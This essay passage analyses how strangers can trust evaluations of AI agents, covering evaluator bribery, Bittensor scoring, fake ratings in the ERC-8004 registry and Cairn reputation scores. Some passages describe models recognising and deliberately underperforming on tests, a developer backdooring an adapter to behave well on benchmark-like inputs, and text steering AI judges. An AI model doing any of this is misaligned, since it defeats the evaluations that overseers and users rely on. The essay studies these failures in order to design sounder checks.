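If B has too few labelled invoices to test A's adapter, it needs an evaluator to run the test. A signature can show which evaluator reported a score of 62%, and a cryptographic proof can show that the score follows from a particular test. Neither shows that the test was sensible or that the evaluator wanted an honest answer.

### What counts as a correct answer

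Somebody has to choose the invoices, decide which readings are correct and set the score at which the adapter is good enough. These choices can affect the result more than the adapter does. If an invoice is due on 3 April and the model returns "3/4/2026", a European company would read the date correctly, but an American one would pay a month early. If 20 of 500 invoices have such dates, accepting or rejecting them changes the score by four percentage points, twice the gain that A claims.

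A simple count of correct readings also gives every error the same weight. An adapter that corrects ten totals of €40 but introduces an error in one of €50,000 raises accuracy by 1.8 points, yet B would probably be better off without it.

Tomašev and colleagues distinguish tasks with objective success criteria, which can go into a strict pass-or-fail contract, from tasks that depend on preference, such as designing a compelling logo. Invoices are an easy case because they are the first kind. For the logo, a person has to say what they want and give feedback on several attempts, because no proof or ledger can supply that judgement.

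### How evaluations go wrong

A can get a misleading score even if every evaluator is honest. If five evaluators each test the adapter on a random sample of 500 invoices, the highest score will be about 2.5 points too high on average. Publishing only that score misleads B in the same way as reporting only the best of forty adapters. B could require evaluators to register each test in a public log before they start it, so that A can't hide the other four tests.

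Bribery is a risk whenever an evaluator's fee is much smaller than what A gains from a good verdict. If a test pays 50 and a false claim is worth 10,000 to A, A can offer the evaluator twenty times its fee and still make a large profit. If anyone may act as an evaluator, A can create its own evaluators instead of bribing one.

Evaluators may also do the job badly, as the weakest scanner on ClawHub did. If the test leaks to A before the evaluation, A could train on it and, if careful, aim for a believable score instead of a perfect one. Even without a leak, an agent can improve on a visible test while getting worse on a hidden one, as happened at Bespoke Labs.

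Some models behave differently when tested. Tomašev and colleagues cite work from 2024 and 2025 in which language models could recognise evaluations and could deliberately do worse on certain tests while keeping their other abilities. These were controlled experiments, and an invoice adapter is unlikely to develop such a strategy by itself. But A could build in a kind of backdoor by training the adapter to behave perfectly on anything that looks like a public benchmark.

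An AI judge can read thousands of answers for very little money, but relying on it as the only evaluator is risky. In *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026) use a small language model to rate every tool that an agent calls, and they cite research showing that short phrases in the text can steer such judges. They instruct their judge to give the lowest possible score to any content that tries to issue instructions, which helps if the judge detects the attempt. A judge built on the same base model as A's adapter is also likely to misread some of the same invoices and so accept the adapter's errors. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents can be reluctant to challenge a request, so a judge may simply agree when B asks it to "confirm the improvement".

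### Paying evaluators to agree

Open networks try to replace a single chosen evaluator with a market. Rao, in *Bittensor*, proposed a network whose members run models, score one another's models and earn new tokens for scoring well. Here *stake* means the tokens a member holds, which give its scores more influence. In Rao's original design (the network has since changed its rules), the calculation for each model is as follows:

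1. Members post their scores to a ledger. Each member has a total score of 1 to divide among the models.
2. The network multiplies each score by the scorer's share of all stake and adds up the results. This gives the model's rank, *R*.
3. It works out *t*, the share of stake whose holders gave the model any score above zero.
4. It computes a consensus factor, *C* = 1/(1 + e^(−10(*t* − 0.5))), which is close to 1 if most of the stake supports the model and close to 0 if little does.
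5. It pays the model's owner in proportion to *R* × *C*.

Suppose a group with 25% of the stake gives its entire score to its own useless model, Y, while everyone else gives theirs to a good model, X. If payments depended on rank alone, Y would get 25% of them. But Y's consensus factor is 0.076, compared with 0.924 for X, so Y gets only 2.7%. Rao claims that this scheme resists collusion by holders of up to half the stake.

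The formula's protection depends on honest members giving bad models a score of exactly zero, because any higher score counts as support. If the honest members gave Y 1% of their scores, perhaps out of caution, *t* for Y would rise to 1 and its share of the payments would rise to about 27%.

Rao adds *bonds* to reward careful scoring. A member that scores a model highly accumulates bonds in it, and half of the payments go to bondholders. Members can therefore profit by backing a good model before others notice it. They can also profit without testing anything, by copying scores from the public ledger. Bonds build up over many rounds, so a copier who is one round late loses little if the rankings change slowly. If most members copy, the consensus may depend on one member's test, and the copiers will repeat any mistakes that member makes.

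The network could have members post hashes of their scores and reveal the scores only after everyone has posted a hash. This stops copying within a round, though members could still reuse the previous round's scores. Planting models with known faults would catch some members who do this, much as the hidden flags in Zhao and colleagues' training scheme catch lazy verifiers.

Paying members for agreement can also discourage accurate reports. If most members test invoice models only on English documents, a member who discovers that the favourite model fails on German ones earns less by reporting it, unless the others soon find out too.

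### Scoring a contribution by what it improves

Rao wanted members to base their scores on how much the network's error would rise if a model were removed. A similar idea works when many strangers train one shared model and send in updates to its weights. The evaluator takes the current weights θ, a peer's proposed change Δ and some test data *D*, and computes

score = *L*(θ; *D*) − *L*(θ + Δ; *D*),

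where *L* is the loss, the model's average error. If the loss is 2.310 without the update and 2.304 with it, the score is 0.006. A useless update scores about zero and a harmful one below zero. The evaluator doesn't need to know what hardware the peer used or whether it followed instructions, so this avoids much of the difficulty of replaying training.

The evaluator has to pick *D* after the peer has sent its update, or the peer could train on *D* itself. It also has to deal with peers that copy, because two identical updates get identical scores even if only one of the peers did any training. One defence is to assign each peer different training data and check whether its update helps more on that data than on other text. A copied update should help most on the data of the peer that made it.

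A falling loss doesn't show that an update is free of backdoors. Anyone who doesn't run the test also has to trust whoever reports the score.

### A public registry of agents and reviews

ERC-8004 is a standard for recording agents' identities and reviews on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, where it has been in use since January 2026. It defines three registries:

- The *identity registry* gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes its services.
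- The *reputation registry* stores ratings. Any account can rate an agent, except those of the agent's owner and authorised operators.
- The *validation registry* is for yes-or-no verdicts from independent checkers, who might repeat the work with a stake at risk, verify a zero-knowledge proof or rely on hardware attestation.

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every identity and reputation entry on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, covering 173,473 agents and 155,300 ratings. They also downloaded the files that the entries link to and looked for payments by the reviewers. They couldn't study the validation registry because they found no confirmed deployment of it on the main networks. An agent assessing an unfamiliar agent could therefore consult only the reviews.

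| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
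| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Xiong and colleagues looked for coordination indirectly, by tracing the account that first sent money to each reviewer and flagging reviewers whose money came from the same source. They ignored smart contracts as sources, but an exchange may pay out from an ordinary account, so strangers who use the same exchange could look related. The behaviour of the largest groups still supports the suspicion of coordination, because their members worked through long lists of agents and gave the same scores with the same labels.

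It is less clear that all these reviewers were trying to inflate scores. Where an agent had both flagged and unflagged ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered its score by a median of 11 points on Ethereum, but raised it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain and barely changed it on Base. Some of the flagged accounts may belong to automated rating services. Their ratings would still be poor evidence, because hardly any came with a sign that the reviewer had used the agent. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the kind of payment agents there commonly use.

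The ratings are also hard to combine. Reviewers choose their own labels and scales, and the same field holds scores out of 5, scores out of 100 and revenue in dollars. On Ethereum, a 4 labelled "review" could be a high score out of 5 or a very low one out of 100.

The registry can return the average of whatever ratings the caller selects, and one extreme rating can overwhelm an average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought it down to zero. Limiting ratings to the range from 0 to 100 would prevent this, but not slower manipulation. To lift the mean of *n* ratings from *m* to a target τ, an attacker needs at least

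*n*(τ − *m*)/(100 − τ)

ratings of 100. An agent with four ratings and a mean of 80 needs four more to reach 90, which would cost about one cent on Base. The median agent needed only one. There was little to gain from this so far, as the median agent on Base whose payments could be traced had received about $0.70. But that is still 259 times the cost of the fake rating.

Xiong and colleagues recommend fixed scales, a median instead of a mean, proof of payment with each rating, and a cap on each funding source's influence. These would make cheating more expensive, but the median and proof of payment offer limited protection. An attacker has to control about half the ratings to set a median at will, and flagged reviewers already supplied 92.6% of the ratings on Base. Proof of payment shows only that money moved, so A could buy its own service from a second account and lose only the transaction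 fee.

The standard's designers warn that the plain average is open to Sybil attacks, and they never offered it as a measure of trust. They expect callers to choose which reviewers to count, or to use an outside service that calculates its own scores. At least one such service exists for agents on Base. But B still has to decide which reviewers or which service to believe.

### From ratings to a reputation

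A better formula can at least stop a handful of ratings from counting for too much. Chard and colleagues built a service called Cairn, where agents rate the tools, data sources and other agents they have used. It relies on *beta reputation*, which starts every agent with one imaginary good rating and one imaginary bad one. If A has 8 good ratings and 2 bad ones, then

α = 1 + 8 = 9, β = 1 + 2 = 3, and the mean is 9/(9 + 3) = 0.75.

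Cairn then moves the mean towards one half, depending on how little evidence there is. With *n* ratings, its confidence is *n*/(*n* + 3), here 10/13 or 0.77, and A's score is

0.77 × 0.75 + 0.23 × 0.5 = 0.69.

An agent with no ratings scores 0.5 with a confidence of zero, so B can tell an unknown agent from a mediocre one. One bad rating lowers a new agent's score only to 0.46. Ratings lose half their weight every three days. If nobody rates A for three days, its record counts as 4 good ratings and 1 bad one, and its score falls to 0.63.

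None of this stops Sybil identities. If A's owner adds ten perfect ratings from accounts it controls, α becomes 19, the mean rises to 0.86 and the score to 0.82. Confidence also rises, from 0.77 to 0.87, because the formula treats the fake ratings as more evidence.

In Chard and colleagues' simulations, the scores were accurate while most raters were honest. When nearly half of the agents gave every peer the lowest rating, the system condemned almost all the honest ones. Whether A can reach that share depends on how many accounts one owner can open.

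A can also improve its score without fake ratings by choosing easy work. Suppose it reads 95% of printed invoices correctly but only 40% of handwritten ones. If it takes equal numbers of both, about 67.5% of its ratings will be good. If it turns down most handwritten invoices, so that they make up only 5% of its jobs, about 92% will be good, although A hasn't improved. Raters on Cairn can attach a description of the task, and B can search for ratings of similar work. If raters filled in the descriptions, a record with no handwritten invoices would be a warning.

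Bad agents can benefit when everyone avoids them. In the simulations, agents that chose partners at random detected almost all the liars. When agents refused to deal with anyone whose score or confidence was too low, detection fell to 0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect, because nobody collected further evidence. Warnings are also harder to find. When Chard and colleagues searched Cairn for tools suited to a task, the right entry appeared in the first five results 34% of the time if most of its ratings were negative, compared with 72% for other entries. B therefore shouldn't take the absence of complaints as a good sign.

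### Several evaluators instead of one

If an evaluator reaches the wrong verdict 20% of the time, a majority of five is wrong only about 6% of the time, as long as their errors are independent. A would also have to bribe three evaluators instead of one. B doesn't have to trust any particular evaluator, only that the five are independent of one another. Five evaluators that use the same AI judge could all be wrong together 20% of the time, and five that belong to one owner protect B no better than a single evaluator.

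Checking evaluators' identities helps only up to a point. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a system in which companies issue certificates to their own agents, rules limit what each agent may do, and signed records link every action to a key. It concedes that collusion between authorised agents can look just like normal cooperation between companies. Similarly, if A's partner is a certified evaluator and approves the adapter as a favour, the certificate, signature and log entry will all be valid.

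### Secret tests

B can reduce the risk that A prepared for the test. The evaluator first publishes a hash of a pool of 10,000 labelled invoices, and A commits to its adapter. A public random number that neither controls then selects 500 invoices from the pool. A can't adjust the adapter to the selected invoices, and the evaluator can't pick invoices that suit A. The other 9,500 stay secret for later tests.

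B still relies on the evaluator to label the invoices correctly and to keep them from A. If the evaluator leaks the whole pool before A commits, A can train on all 10,000 invoices and the test no longer works. The invoices may also differ from B's. The evaluator can make the test harder for a model to recognise by mixing it with ordinary work, but only if A's model is running as a service or the evaluator has real invoices.

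### Verdicts that anyone can recompute

An evaluator can publish its data and its rule so that others can work out the verdict themselves. Cairn keeps every rating in an append-only log, and replaying the log reproduces its scores exactly. If an operator quietly raised a friend's score, an outsider with a copy of the log could replay it and find the discrepancy.

Kroehl (2026), in *Trust Without Trusting*, applies this to marketplaces and other closed groups that set their own rules of admission. A rule such as "admit this standard once enough independent companies use it" needs someone to count the companies and judge whether they are independent, and that person becomes the one everybody has to trust. Kroehl, whose company sells the system he describes, proposes five conditions that anyone can calculate from public data:

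- a minimum time has passed since the thresholds were fixed
- enough participants have passed a check for Sybil identities
- they belong to enough separate clusters
- no participant has too much of the vote
- no cluster has too much of the total

All five have to hold. Clusters come from the record of who endorses whom, not from what participants say about themselves, so a crowd of fake accounts that endorse one another should count as one cluster. This is harder to cheat than a simple count, though a patient attacker could still try to build several groups that avoid endorsing each other.

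Recomputation lets B catch an evaluator that breaks its own rule, but B still has to judge the data and the rule, including the thresholds someone chose for it. Kroehl argues that recomputation makes the problem of the trusted measurer disappear, which is right for the calculation but not for the data. For example, anyone can recompute the averages in the ERC-8004 registry from the public ratings, but on Base more than nine tenths of those ratings come from flagged accounts.

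### Audits in protected hardware

If A wants to keep its weights secret and the evaluator wants to reuse its test, they can run the evaluation in a protected area of a chip instead of publishing everything. A sends in the encrypted adapter, the evaluator sends in the encrypted test invoices, and the program inside computes the score. The chip then signs a report that links the score to the hashes of the adapter, the test and the program. Neither side sees the other's files, and the evaluator can't report 62% if the program computed 55%.

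The signed report covers only part of the question. Allen and colleagues divide an automated decision into what a person intends, the program meant to carry it out, the input and the output. In their example, a driver wants a car to stop at stop signs. Trusted hardware can certify that the car's program produced a given output from a given video, but not that the program recognises stop signs. Similarly, an attested audit can certify that a scoring program accepted "3/4/2026" as the correct date, though B would have rejected it. B no longer has to trust the evaluator to run the test honestly, but it still has to trust the choice of test and program, the chip makers, and whoever has physical access to the machine.

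### Comparing verdicts with what happened later

B can eventually check an evaluator's past verdicts against how the adapters performed in real use. If B's suppliers confirm which payments arrived, for example, B can see how often the adapter misread an invoice. If 30 of the 100 adapters approved by one evaluator performed badly, but only 5 of the 100 approved by another did, B has a reason to prefer the second evaluator that doesn't depend on reputation. The comparison is fairer if both evaluators judged similar adapters.

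Outcomes come from real work instead of a test, so A can't prepare by obtaining the questions. But B has to be able to observe the outcome, and relying on reports from other users brings back the problem of fake reviews. B also learns little from outcomes about the adapters an evaluator rejected, because nobody used them. An evaluator that rejects good adapters could therefore keep an excellent record, unless someone tests a few of the rejected ones where they can do no harm.

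The evidence may also come too late. Chard and colleagues simulated agents that answered correctly at first and then always gave wrong answers. Cairn caught 95% of them within the simulated period, but only after they had given some wrong answers. If the first wrong answer redirects a payment of €50,000, A may not care what happens to its score afterwards. ERC-8004 makes a good record easier to acquire, because an agent's identity is a token that its owner can sell, and the ratings belong to the identity. The buyer could install a different model and start with the seller's reputation.
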